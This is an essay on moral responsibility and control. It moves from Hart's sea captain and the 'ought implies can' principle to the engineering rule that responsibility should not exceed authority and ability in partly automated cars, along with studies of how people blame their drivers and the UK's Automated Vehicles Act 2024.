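# Can a person rightly be held responsible for more than they control?

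## What "responsible" means, and what counts as control

To hold people morally responsible for something is, roughly, to treat them as appropriate targets of praise or blame for it, or to demand that they explain themselves. A tradition going back at least to Aristotle holds that people are not responsible for what was beyond their control.

A ship's captain is a difficult case for that tradition. While the captain sleeps at night, one officer steers, someone else minds the engines, and the captain controls nothing. Yet the captain is as responsible for the ship as at noon, and will be among the first who have to explain why if it runs aground. Sleeping need not be negligent, since nobody can stay awake for a whole voyage. Engineers who design systems that people and machines run together have a "consistency rule" that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority or ability. The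 sleeping captain's position seems to break this rule every night. Whether it does depends on which sense of "responsible" is meant, and on how far back in time one looks for control.

### One captain, several senses

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a story about a sea captain to show how many things "responsible" can mean. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the wreck that killed everyone else on the ship. People wondered whether he was mad, but doctors thought he was responsible for his actions. He insisted that unusually bad winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart himself adds that the captain is morally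 responsible for the deaths.

Deborah Johnson, in *Responsibility: Anglo-American Perspectives*, sets out the four senses of responsibility that Hart drew from the story. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a person's position, such as captain, doctor or mother. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought an event about, which may be a person or something like a storm. A driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack is causally responsible for the resulting crash, but may be entirely innocent. Liability responsibility belongs to whoever has to pay damages, make compensation or sometimes give an account of what happened. The doctors in Hart's story were judging capacity responsibility, which is the mental ability, chiefly to reason and to govern one's own behaviour, without which it makes no sense to hold someone responsible for anything.

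On Johnson's account, blame usually requires several of these at once: the person had the capacity, did something they should not have done (which may simply mean failing in a duty of their role), and caused the harm by that act or omission. Johnson's example is a bank's night guard who forgets to check a door and so lets a burglar in. Hart's captain also meets every condition. Having the role is not enough for blame, however. The captain asleep in the cabin has the role and presumably the capacity, but nothing in the story so far counts as a failure.

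Later philosophers have distinguished more senses of the word. Nicole Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, separates six concepts and traces several common kinds of dispute about responsibility to differences among them. One of the added concepts is virtue responsibility, a trait of character. According to a summary of Vincent's scheme on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), people mean this when they call someone a responsible individual who takes their duties seriously. Hart also describes his captain as lacking it. It will matter little in what follows, because a person of excellent character may still have to answer for a wreck.

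How the senses connect is less settled than the list suggests. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann imagine a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but is not to blame for them. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally as well as causally responsible. In both cases, her role also gives her duties, such as making sure that the room is sealed or that the tubes have no cracks. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that moral responsibility always rests on some causal involvement, though they count giving an order that someone else carries out as involvement.

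A captain who was doing nothing at the time could still meet that condition through an omission. Philosophers disagree about whether a failure to act, being an absence, can strictly cause anything. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that it may be enough that the harm would not have happened if the person had acted. The captain would then be involved because of something left undone, perhaps days earlier.

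### Before the event and after it

Role responsibility is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls prospective responsibility, which is a duty held in advance to guard against some kind of harm or ensure that something is the case. Retrospective responsibility is being the person who must answer, pay or take the blame once something has happened. "The captain is responsible" can mean either, which is much of the reason the sleeping captain looks so paradoxical.

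A prospective responsibility need not be a duty to do something personally. Peter Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, describes a company's principal accountant who is responsible for the filing of a tax return by five o'clock. An assistant also has authority to file it. The accountant has a duty to see that someone files the return in time, and can meet it without doing anything if the assistant files. Similarly, the captain owes passengers and crew a ship in safe hands, and may be doing exactly what that duty requires after putting a competent officer on watch and going to bed. What the captain owes if the officer then hits a rock is a separate question.

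The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses a captain to show the usual link between the two kinds. He is responsible for the ship's safety, so people will hold him responsible for a shipwreck, because they think he might have prevented it if he had taken that duty more seriously. But the same article notes that people sometimes take on a responsibility that does not depend on that thought. Someone who hires a car may have to pay part of the repair bill after an accident that was not their fault, because the contract makes them carry that risk.

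"Held responsible" therefore covers at least three conditions, and a person can be in one without being in the others.

The mildest sense is answerability. A person is answerable when others may rightly demand that they explain and justify their conduct, whether or not they were at fault. This is close to the first political use of "responsibility", a word that settled into European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about governments that would be responsible to the people. R. A. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the moral version with a neighbour who admits to having driven into your parked car and badly damaged it. It would be hasty to blame the neighbour at once, but reasonable to expect an explanation, and to object if the neighbour shrugged and walked off. The explanation might be a justification (a small boy ran into the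 road, and the parked car was the better thing to hit) or an excuse (the steering failed, in a car the neighbour had looked after properly). In both cases the neighbour had something to answer for and has answered for it. Duff argues that we can morally demand answers before anyone has shown fault, even where the harm turns out to be a pure accident.

Duff contrasts these replies with a denial that there is anything to answer for. A driver whom an unforeseeable fit has knocked unconscious did not act at all, and so can say that the collision was not their doing. The captain in the cabin was unconscious too. Few people would accept "I was asleep" from a captain as the same kind of reply, and the reason seems to lie in the role. Duff's driver has to answer as the author of an action, whereas a captain has to answer for a ship, including what other people did with it. Answerability in the sense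 used here takes in both. (Some philosophers use the word more narrowly, for the assessment of a person's own judgments about what was worth doing.)

A person is blameworthy if they are a fitting target of blame or resentment. The neighbour is blameworthy if their answer for what they did is not good enough, for example that they were not paying attention or that they swerved to save a snail.

Liability is being open to a sanction or a duty to compensate, usually in law. Duff also uses the word for exposure to moral blame, but the two are worth separating because either can occur without the other. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. Most people think John should pay something because otherwise Jane will bear the loss, not because he is wicked. He is liable without being blameworthy. A guest who breaks a host's vase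 through mere carelessness deserves some blame but is not liable to conviction for criminal damage in England, because, as Duff explains, the offence requires intention or recklessness. Lawyers call liability strict when the law imposes it without requiring intention, recklessness or negligence.

### Ability, authority and control

"Control" also has several meanings that people confuse. Here, having control means actually influencing events so that they go as one intends. This normally requires repeatedly noticing what is happening, choosing a response, and carrying it out. A driver who has stopped noticing what is happening has lost control, even with both hands on the wheel.

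Ability, in the wide sense used here, is having the skill, information, time and other resources that a task needs. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, divides roughly the same things into ability proper (skills, physical capacities and knowledge) and opportunity, which is being in a situation that lets one use them. A good chess player has the ability to beat an opponent who refuses to play, but not the opportunity. Vranas adds that ability does not guarantee success, or even make it likely, since one can be able to beat a player to whom one usually loses.

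Authority is permission to do something or to order it done. Authority and control can exist separately. A passenger who seizes the wheel has some control of the ship but no authority over it. A lookout may see the rocks and know what to do, yet have no authority to change course. The captain, asleep at three in the morning, has full authority over the ship and the skill to sail it, but doesn't know where it is heading and has no control of it.

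The captain had no control at that moment, but had a good deal the afternoon before, over who would stand the night watch, how well they had trained, the state of the radar, and the standing orders on when to wake the captain. Before that, the captain could have refused the voyage. So we need to distinguish control at the moment of the harm from earlier control over the conditions that led to it.

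Ordinary judgments of responsibility often draw on earlier control. If the neighbour's steering failed, the neighbour could not at that point have avoided the parked car. But if it failed because the neighbour never had the car checked, Duff observes, the neighbour can be blamed for that neglect. Duff also discusses the English offence of being found drunk in a highway. A court can convict a man of this even if he was in the highway only because police officers carried him there. Duff thinks that unjust, unless they had to carry him only because he had chosen to get drunk. In that case, his being there resulted from something he did control. Aristotle had already allowed that people may escape blame for what they do in an impaired state and still, perhaps, deserve it for getting into that state.

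Philosophers call the result derivative responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility quotes a principle of Carolina Sartorio's on which, if an agent is responsible for X and X causes Y, the agent is also responsible for Y, provided that certain conditions about knowledge hold. Roughly, the agent must have foreseen the likely consequences, or could and should have foreseen them. Suppose X is a captain's decision to put an exhausted officer on watch, and Y is the grounding. If the captain knew that the officer was exhausted, the captain is responsible for both. If the captain had no way of knowing, the principle does not make the captain responsible for the grounding.

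This raises a difficulty in nearly every real case, because some kinds of earlier control are more closely connected to the harm than others. An order to wake the captain in fog bears directly on what happens in fog. The decision to go to sea bears equally on every mishap of the voyage, and hardly at all on any particular one. John could have been sure of not breaking Jane's things in the china shop only by never going in. If having been free to stay away counts as control, people control almost every harm they are involved in, and a ban on blame without control would excuse almost no one. But if only steering the ship counts, a captain loses control of it whenever an officer takes over the watch.

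### Two principles about control

Two principles stand behind the feeling that responsibility should not outrun control, and people often treat them as one.

The control condition is the principle that people are morally responsible only for what was under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states it as a matter of degree: people are open to moral assessment only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. The principle is intuitive, since we tend to stop being angry at a woman who steps on our toes once we learn that someone pushed her. The entry treats the principle as mainly about responsibility, praise and blame, which leaves open whether someone who breaks a vase because of factors outside their control should pay for it. The principle also faces a large class of apparent counterexamples, known as cases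 of moral luck.

"Ought implies can" is the principle that a person is obliged to do something only if they are able to do it. Vranas defends the principle and applies it at the time the person has the obligation. If a person has an obligation in the morning to keep an appointment that evening, then in the morning they must have both the ability and the opportunity to keep it. This leaves open whether they still have the ability, the opportunity or the obligation in the afternoon.

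The control condition limits blame for what has already happened, while "ought implies can" limits what a person now has a duty to do. In Vranas's example, an accountant has a duty to see that a return is filed by five. At five minutes to five, just as the accountant's assistant is about to file it, the company's computer network crashes, and the accountant can no longer get it filed in time. If "ought" implies "can", the accountant no longer has that duty. Suppose we add that the accountant had left the papers in a drawer for a month. The duty is still gone, but the control condition doesn't protect the accountant from blame, because the delay was under the accountant's control.

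The control condition can also apply where "ought implies can" does not. Suppose a driver who keeps to every rule of the road kills a dog that runs out in front of the car. The driver could fulfil every duty and did, so "ought implies can" has no bearing on the case. But the control condition rules out blaming this driver more than an equally careful driver who met no dog.

In the captain's case, "ought implies can" applies to what the captain has a duty to do at three in the morning, and the control condition applies to what anyone may blame the captain for later that morning. Neither principle, as stated, covers answerability or a duty to pay. Both also leave open whether the relevant control or ability is what a person has at the moment of the harm or what they had the day before.

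Responsibility can mean a prospective duty, answerability, blameworthiness or liability, and control can mean control at the moment of the harm or earlier control over the conditions that led to it. The question is therefore which kind of responsibility may exceed which kind of control, and on what conditions.

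## The driver of a partly automated car: the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability

Many cars now on sale can steer, brake and keep their distance for long stretches, as long as the driver watches the road and is ready to take over. Suppose that after an hour without trouble, such a car meets a situation its software cannot handle and sounds an alarm. The driver, who has been thinking about dinner, needs several seconds to work out what is happening but has only two, and the car crashes. The manufacturer's terms of use made the driver responsible the whole time, but under the consistency rule nobody should have given the driver that responsibility, because the driver could not do what it required.

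The rule does not allow any kind of responsibility to exceed control. Engineers have built test cars on that principle, but they made an exception to it almost immediately.

### Responsibility inside authority, authority inside ability

The human-factors engineer Frank Flemisch and five colleagues published the rule in 2012, in a paper about how people and machines can share control of a vehicle. Authority, they wrote, should not exceed ability, and responsibility should not exceed authority. One can make this exact by listing control tasks, such as keeping in lane, braking for an obstacle or taking over in fog. For any one person at any one moment, let R be the set of tasks the person is responsible for, A the set the person has authority to perform, and B the set the person is able to perform. The rule is then

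R ⊆ A ⊆ B

where "⊆" means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. It follows that R ⊆ B: people should be responsible only for what they are able to do.

The engineers mostly wrote about sizes, saying that responsibility should not be "bigger" than ability. Sets express the idea better, because the tasks a driver is responsible for should all be among the tasks the driver can do. A driver might be able to steer but not to brake in time, and be responsible for braking but not for steering. That driver has as much ability as responsibility, but still cannot do the one thing required.

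The formula only sets upper limits on responsibility. It holds even if nobody is responsible for how a car drives, because R is then empty for everyone, and an empty set lies inside every other set. Flemisch's group therefore added that whoever has more control should carry more responsibility. Where a machine has control, they gave its share to the people behind it, such as its developers. They also observed that ability and authority can create a responsibility, as when someone walks past a person in danger whom they could have helped.

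They credited their starting point, a "double bind" between authority and responsibility, to Woods and Cook's *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* (2002) and Dekker's *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002). *Nine Steps* is a set of maxims for organisations responding to failure. Dekker's article is about a related problem, the way hindsight makes an accident look easy to avoid. But the double bind was already familiar to people who studied accidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the managers of one American nuclear plant ordered staff to follow every written procedure exactly. The procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a bad procedure, and also if they followed one and got a bad result. They were responsible for the outcome but had no authority over the method, and they coped by secretly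 working around the rules.

The 2012 paper added ability to this pair. Ability matters for cars because a driver with a steering wheel and a brake pedal can have full authority over the car but, like the driver in the opening example, lack the time to use it.

### The rule in a test car

Flemisch's group turned the rule into a diagram for designers. A horizontal scale runs from complete human control to complete machine control. Bars above the scale show which divisions of control the human can handle and which the human may use, and bars below it show the same for the machine. If the human must do at least a fifth of the work, the machine's ability bar stops short of the fully automated end. Arrows show who may change the division, with a dashed arrow for a party that may only propose a change. The letter C marks how the two are currently supposed to share control, and R marks how they share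 responsibility. A designer can then look for anyone who has more responsibility than their ability and authority cover.

Responsibility (R) is the hardest mark to place. After an accident, a court may split the damages 20 to 80, but before one, the division of responsibility is usually described only in words. The makers are responsible for ensuring that the machine behaves as current standards require, and the user is responsible for using it as the manual describes.

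The engineers applied the diagram to HAVEit (Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport), a European Union research project. The driver could choose among three modes: assisted, semi-automated with adaptive cruise control, and highly automated. In normal conditions all three were available, and the car could suggest a change of mode but not make one. If bad conditions degraded the sensors, the car's ability shrank and the highly automated mode was no longer available. This reduced the car's authority along with its ability, as the rule requires.

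The car warned the driver before it reached a situation it could not manage. It gave up control only on clear evidence that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with some force on the wheel or a pedal. Control and responsibility passed to the driver at the same moment. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop and waited. This design avoids most of the trouble in the opening example, because the driver never becomes responsible for a task before being able to do it.

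HAVEit also shows that a designer can restore consistency between a driver's control and responsibility by changing either one. When the car detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted, it could start to hand back some of the driving. The engineers gave "responsibility issues" as the reason, presumably because a driver who remains responsible has to stay attentive. They took the driver's responsibility as given and increased the driver's control to match it.

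### The driver who may always override

The exception concerns emergencies. When a collision was so close that no human could react in time, the HAVEit car took authority to act, switched to full automation and dealt with the danger. Because the driver was unable to respond, the rule required that the driver lose authority over the task until the danger was past. But the engineers let the driver take back control at any moment. They acknowledged the inconsistency and said they had accepted it because the law required that a driver could always override the automation.

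This breaks the A ⊆ B part of the rule, because the driver has authority to do something the driver is not able to do. It does not by itself break R ⊆ A. If the driver also stays responsible for the outcome, R ⊆ B fails as well. The retained authority makes this second failure easy to miss, because someone may say afterwards that the driver could have overridden the car and so must answer for not doing it.

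In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that it is unwise to blame an operator merely for having had full authority if there was too little time for a human to decide and act. They also quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, the kind of law that the HAVEit engineers had to respect, under which every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". In reality, drivers sometimes fail to brake, or start to change lanes into the path of a faster car.

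Inagaki and Sheridan use probability to argue that a machine should sometimes act without asking the driver. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. Let p be the probability that the computer detects the danger, q the probability that it detects the driver's inaction, and r the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. A system that only warns prevents the accident with probability p × q × r, and a system that brakes by itself does so with probability p × q. With illustrative values of 0.95 for p, 0.99 for q and 0.7 for r, warning works about 66% of the time and automatic braking about 94%. But mistakes are more serious when the system brakes by itself, because a false warning is annoying, whereas false emergency braking may cause a collision from behind.

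In simulator experiments by Inagaki and other colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking well. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. A compromise is to stiffen the steering wheel but still let the driver force the manoeuvre. This gives drivers somewhat more authority than their ability warrants, which may be useful when the computer is wrong. The second half of the rule therefore seems to be a default that good designers will sometimes set aside.

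### Is the rule about fairness or about good design?

Flemisch's group gives two reasons for the rule in the 2012 paper. The moral reason, stated in a single sentence, is that responsibility without sufficient authority and ability "would not be fair". The practical reason is that such an inconsistency may build up tensions and lead to bad results. The extreme case, they say, would be automation that does all of the driving while the human keeps all of the responsibility.

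The paper's definition of "responsibility" combines a moral obligation to behave correctly, a duty to deal with something, and the state of being accountable or to blame. How widely the appeal to fairness applies depends on which sense is meant. Designers assign responsibility beforehand to motivate people, and others judge those people by it afterwards. The paper's most careful statement of the rule covers only the responsibility assigned beforehand, called prospective responsibility. The complaint here is that it is unfair to demand that drivers do what they cannot do, which is a version of "ought implies can". The complaint becomes the control condition when it is applied to blame after a crash.

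Fairness does not so clearly rule out the other kinds of responsibility. Asking drivers to explain what happened wrongs nobody, even if it turns out they could not have prevented it. And if a car that nobody could have stopped injures a cyclist, making the driver's insurer pay may be fairer than leaving the cyclist to pay, much as it may be fair for John to pay for Jane's vase. So the moral reason supports a narrower rule than the one the engineers wrote, one that limits duties and blame but has little bearing on answerability or liability.

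The practical reason covers every kind of responsibility but supports the rule less firmly, because it depends on what effects mismatches have. The nuclear plant is some evidence that they do harm, since safety suffers when workers hide how they work. Yet the engineers think that responsibility motivates people, so a mismatch might sometimes be useful. Drivers who expect to be blamed may watch the road more closely, or refuse to buy a car that demands too much of them. If so, a designer or legislator would have to weigh the benefit against the harm, and the practical reason would not justify a general ban on mismatches.

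### Whose abilities count?

The paper's examples make the rule look less strict than its wording suggests. If something goes wrong while a parent and a small child cross a busy road hand in hand, the engineers write, the parent "will be held completely responsible". An airline captain will usually also be held responsible if a less experienced co-pilot causes an accident while flying the aircraft. A rider keeps most of the responsibility for a horse even on a loose rein, although the horse is stronger and reacts faster. The breeder or owner becomes responsible only if the horse acts outside the accepted range of behaviour.

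In each case someone answers for movements that another creature made. Flemisch's group did not present these cases as violations of the rule, and their definition of ability explains why they might not be. It includes the resources at a person's disposal, such as time, tools and personnel, so the abilities of one's personnel count as one's own. On that definition, the ship's captain, asleep at three in the morning, is able to keep the ship off the rocks because the officer on watch is able to.

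This is a sensible way to describe organisations. Vranas's accountant, for example, is able in this sense to meet the tax deadline through an assistant. But if the clause has no limits, anyone with enough staff would count as able to do whatever the staff could do, and no chief executive could ever have too much responsibility under the rule. Because automation is a tool at the driver's disposal, everything the car can do would likewise fall within the driver's ability. Automation that did all the driving while the human kept all the responsibility would then satisfy the rule, although the engineers call this case the extreme violation of it.

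A resource should therefore count towards a person's ability only to the extent that the person can direct it. A captain can normally instruct the officer of the watch, check the officer's work and put someone else on duty. The driver of a partly automated car can switch the system on and off, but cannot inspect its software, train it or tell it which obstacles to respond to. The driver often learns of a weakness in the system only when the alarm sounds. The engineers' list of resources also includes time, and two seconds may be too little to use any of the others.

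With this limit, the captain fits the rule only in part, because a captain can leave the ship in competent hands but can't prevent a competent officer's sudden slip. If R includes "the ship never touches a rock", it exceeds B on any reading that doesn't make the rule empty. So the rule needs an exact statement of what a person is responsible for.

### Ability at the moment of the crash, or before it

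Flemisch returned to the rule twelve years later, with new co-authors, in work on "meaningful human control". That phrase comes from a 2014 debate about autonomous weapons and refers to the kind of control people would need to keep to remain accountable for what such weapons do. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) add autonomy to the chain of concepts and put accountability at the end. They write that only people with enough ability, authority and autonomy to control a situation should count as having meaningful human control of it, "for which they can be made accountable". *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper from the same year, keeps the short version, in which capability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent.

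The longer treatment also deals with a case that the 2012 wording handles badly. A drunk driver causes an accident while unable to perceive the road properly or steer. If ability means ability at the moment of the crash, the rule would forbid blaming the driver, a conclusion almost nobody accepts. Drawing on philosophers' work on free will, Flemisch and colleagues reply that the driver is blameworthy for having chosen to drink, knowing they would drive later. This is the derivative responsibility described earlier, and it means that R ⊆ B has to allow for what a person was able to do earlier.

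It is harder to say how much earlier. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish direct control, where someone watches and reacts as events happen, from indirect control, where someone shapes events in advance, such as by writing rules of engagement for soldiers. They argue that as the time between the two grows and the system becomes more complex, the effects of indirect control become so unpredictable that most people would stop calling it effective or meaningful. This is a matter of degree, and they give no point at which accountability ends.

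One could hold the driver in the opening example responsible for an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver, because this person also chose to get into the car and switch the system on. But derivative responsibility depends on foresight, and many drivers may not know how much the automation will impair them, whereas drinkers know what alcohol does. Automation reduces a driver's ability more gradually, and through normal use of the product. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to rely on it too much, lose practice and lose track of what is happening around them. Their minds wander without their choosing it, and even highly trained pilots find it hard to monitor an autopilot for long. The system's designers have much better reason to know this, so if earlier control justifies blame, a good share of it would fall on the people who decided how the car should hand over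 control and how much warning it should give.

### Whom people blame

The public does not seem to reason that way. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories. In every story, a car drives itself successfully for a long time until a dangerous situation suddenly arises. The car prompts the driver to take over, the driver fails to, and the car crashes. The driver had been attentive in one story. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by deliberately using the entertainment system or because their mind had wandered.

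Participants, rating from 0 to 100, judged distracted drivers about 31 points less aware of the situation than attentive ones, and the less aware they thought a driver was, the less able they thought the driver was to take control. The consistency rule requires that less able drivers be held less responsible, but Beckers and colleagues found no such effect. Participants held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones (with a wide 99% confidence interval, from 0.3 to 21.5), with no detectable difference between drivers who had been playing with a screen and those who had been daydreaming. In the researchers' statistical model, participants held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Responsibility did not shift towards either of them as the driver's ability fell.

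Participants' written explanations suggest that they were thinking about earlier control and about duty. Many said that drivers should have supervised the car. Participants also said that drivers had chosen to buy or use it and could have read in the manual what they were expected to do. Beckers and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect drivers to supervise the car in this way, because the duty demands more vigilance than people have. They call the result a "culpability gap", in which the driver receives most of the blame despite having a reduced ability to change the outcome.

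Their experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. They asked how far each party was "responsible for the accident", and deliberately did not specify whether they meant legal, causal, moral or role responsibility. Someone who gave the driver 90 points may have meant that the driver failed in a duty, or would have to pay, without feeling much resentment. The stories also described distraction without stating that the crash was unavoidable, and did not explain how automation affects attention. Most participants had little or no experience of such cars (137 never drove one and 64 rarely did). Still, it is hard to defend treating the daydreamer and the screen user alike, because only the screen user chose to give up an ability.

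More recent work only partly fits this picture. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies of accidents involving humans and autonomous machines. Participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. In the third study, blaming one party more went with blaming the other less, a shift that Beckers and colleagues had looked for but not found. The results may differ because the car in the 2022 experiment signalled for help, as designed, so readers may not have thought it had broken a norm. If so, people can shift blame away from the driver, but only when they see that another party did something wrong, which the driver's inability does not show.

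Research on fully automated vehicles is also mixed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews one study in which participants assigned some responsibility even to occupants without direct control, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. In another, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle crashed than when a human-driven one did. Neither study repeats the 2022 experiment, but both suggest that people consider foresight and duty as well as control.

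Popular opinion cannot settle whether drivers deserve the blame, but it affects what happens to them through juries, newspapers and legislation. It also gives manufacturers little reason to change a design that leaves the driver responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the position of such drivers a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision and absorbs the force, which protects the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control of the system, and this protects the technology's reputation. Flemisch and colleagues cite the moral crumple zone as a case where their rule is broken, because people become accountable without enough ability to control the machine.

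Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flew the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice at that kind of flying, and they had to take over when it was most difficult. Elish can accept that the operators were at fault and still object that attention is confined to them.

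Dekker helps explain why it stops there. Investigators who know how an accident ended can trace events backwards and find moments when the operator could have prevented it. These moments often did not look like choices to the operator at the time. Investigators also tend to assume that the operator should have noticed any information that was available. One of Dekker's examples is a military helicopter that crashed in Scotland in 1994, killing all 29 people aboard. The official inquiry found the pilots grossly negligent. It did not look seriously into possible faults in the aircraft, although there had been many reports of computerised helicopters whose flight controls moved without any command. The British government set the finding aside in 2011, after an independent review.

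Elish's phrase can mislead if people apply it to every operator who is blamed. A driver who climbs into the back seat while the car is moving is not a crumple zone, because that driver gave up an ability they could have used. To show that blame is misplaced, one needs to know what the operator could have done, what they could have known beforehand, and who else could have prevented the accident.

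### The user-in-charge in British law

The United Kingdom has put part of the consistency rule into legislation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, an "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator. This is typically the manufacturer or software developer, which has taken on responsibility for how the car behaves.

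The immunity has limits. A user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car. The car may also issue a "transition demand", a request that the user take over within a set period. Once that period ends, the user is responsible for the driving again, even if they have not touched the wheel. But the Act requires the period to be long enough for a person to prepare and take control. The car must also keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who never responds. This is close to what the HAVEit engineers built. The user therefore has time to become able to drive before becoming responsible for the driving again. Someone who ignores the demand because they are drunk has lost that ability through their own earlier choice.

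The immunity is also limited to offences. An Act of 2018 had already settled who pays for injuries. When an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Parliament thus separated liability from blame, which the argument about fairness supports.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the immunity depends on an authorisation scheme that needs further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

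Even then, the Act will not help the driver in the opening example, because it covers only cars that can drive safely with nobody watching. If a car needs constant supervision, the person in the driving seat remains the driver in law, however much of the steering and braking the car does. A prosecutor would still have to show that the person drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver. But a competent and careful driver would presumably watch the car, and research on attention suggests that few people can do that for an hour.

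## An appointment that can no longer be kept: does "ought" imply "can"?

Adam promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, knowing that he will then be unable to arrive on time. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published this case in 1984 as a counterexample to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Under the principle, Adam no longer has a duty to meet Brown at six once the film starts. But if he rang from the cinema, Brown could naturally tell him that he ought to be at the meeting place.

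The case bears on the consistency rule because the most direct argument that the rule is a moral requirement relies on "ought implies can." If that principle is false, a defender of the rule needs another argument, such as an appeal to fairness.

### Which time, and which "can"?

In Vranas's version of the principle, a person can have an obligation to do something only while they have the ability and opportunity to do it, even if the action is due later. At four o'clock Adam can still reach Brown by six, so he can have the obligation then, but at half past five he can't get there in time, so he doesn't have it.

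The obligation in question is objective, meaning that it depends on the facts and not on what the person believes. In *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Yishai Cohen (2017) explains why it has to be. People can have good reason to think they can do something that they can't, and in one sense they then ought to do it.

"Can" is harder to define. In *Reasons and Abilities*, John Gardner (2013) asks whether it covers what I am able to do as things stand, what I could do if my will were not weak, or what is humanly possible even if I could never do it. Vranas disregards reluctance and danger, so in his sense a woman who can't bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is able to do it, and so is someone who would die in the attempt.

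### From the principle to the consistency rule

In a 1986 paper called *Responsibilities*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin treated being responsible for an outcome as having a duty to see to it that the outcome comes about. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, later used the same idea to explain forward-looking responsibility. With it, the argument takes three steps:

1. If a person is prospectively responsible for an outcome at time t, then at t that person has a duty to see to it that the outcome occurs.
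2. If a person has a duty at t to do something, then at t that person is able to do it.
3. So if a person is prospectively responsible for an outcome at t, then at t that person is able to see to it that the outcome occurs.

The conclusion is R ⊆ B, for prospective responsibility only. The argument is valid, but it does not give the engineers quite what they wanted.

For one thing, it leaves out authority. To show that responsibility should not exceed authority, one would have to add that nobody has a duty to do what they aren't permitted to do. That is doubtful, since a lookout who sees rocks ahead and finds nobody at the wheel probably ought to turn it, even without permission to steer.

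If "ought" implies "can" by the meaning of the words, nobody can have a duty that exceeds their ability, so nobody can break this part of the rule. A manufacturer that tells drivers to take over in two seconds has then given them no duty, not even an unfair one. It has only said that they have one, and perhaps arranged for others to treat them as if they did. In *Demanding the Impossible*, Michael Kühler (2015) asks whether such a demand is a conceptual mistake or merely unfair. The engineers called it unfair, which assumes that one can really make the demand.

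The biggest gap is that ability, in Vranas's sense, does not require that success be likely, so a driver with one chance in ten of avoiding the crash can presumably avoid it. Vranas also holds that nicotine addicts and kleptomaniacs are able to resist their impulses, since they do resist when they have to. By that standard, most people are probably able to watch a road for an hour while the car drives itself. A consistency rule based on this principle alone would therefore permit many of the assignments that Flemisch's group wanted to rule out. Robert Stern makes a related point about morality in general in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?* (2004), where he argues that the case for the principle is too weak for us to use it to determine how much morality may ask of us. Anyone who objects to a one-in-ten chance has to argue that the demand is unreasonable, which is an argument about fairness.

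### Results, precautions and explanations

The argument concerns duties to secure a result. Many of the duties that go with a position are of another kind.

If "ought" implies "can", the accountant whose network crashes at five to five no longer has a duty to get the tax return filed. But the accountant may also have had a duty to take precautions, such as preparing the return a week early and finding out how to file it if the network failed. Someone who did these things has met that duty in full, even though the return is late. The accountant may also have a duty to explain the next morning what went wrong, which the crash doesn't prevent.

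French lawyers similarly distinguish obligations of result from obligations of means. A haulier normally owes the customer delivery of the goods, whereas a doctor normally owes the patient competent treatment, not a cure.

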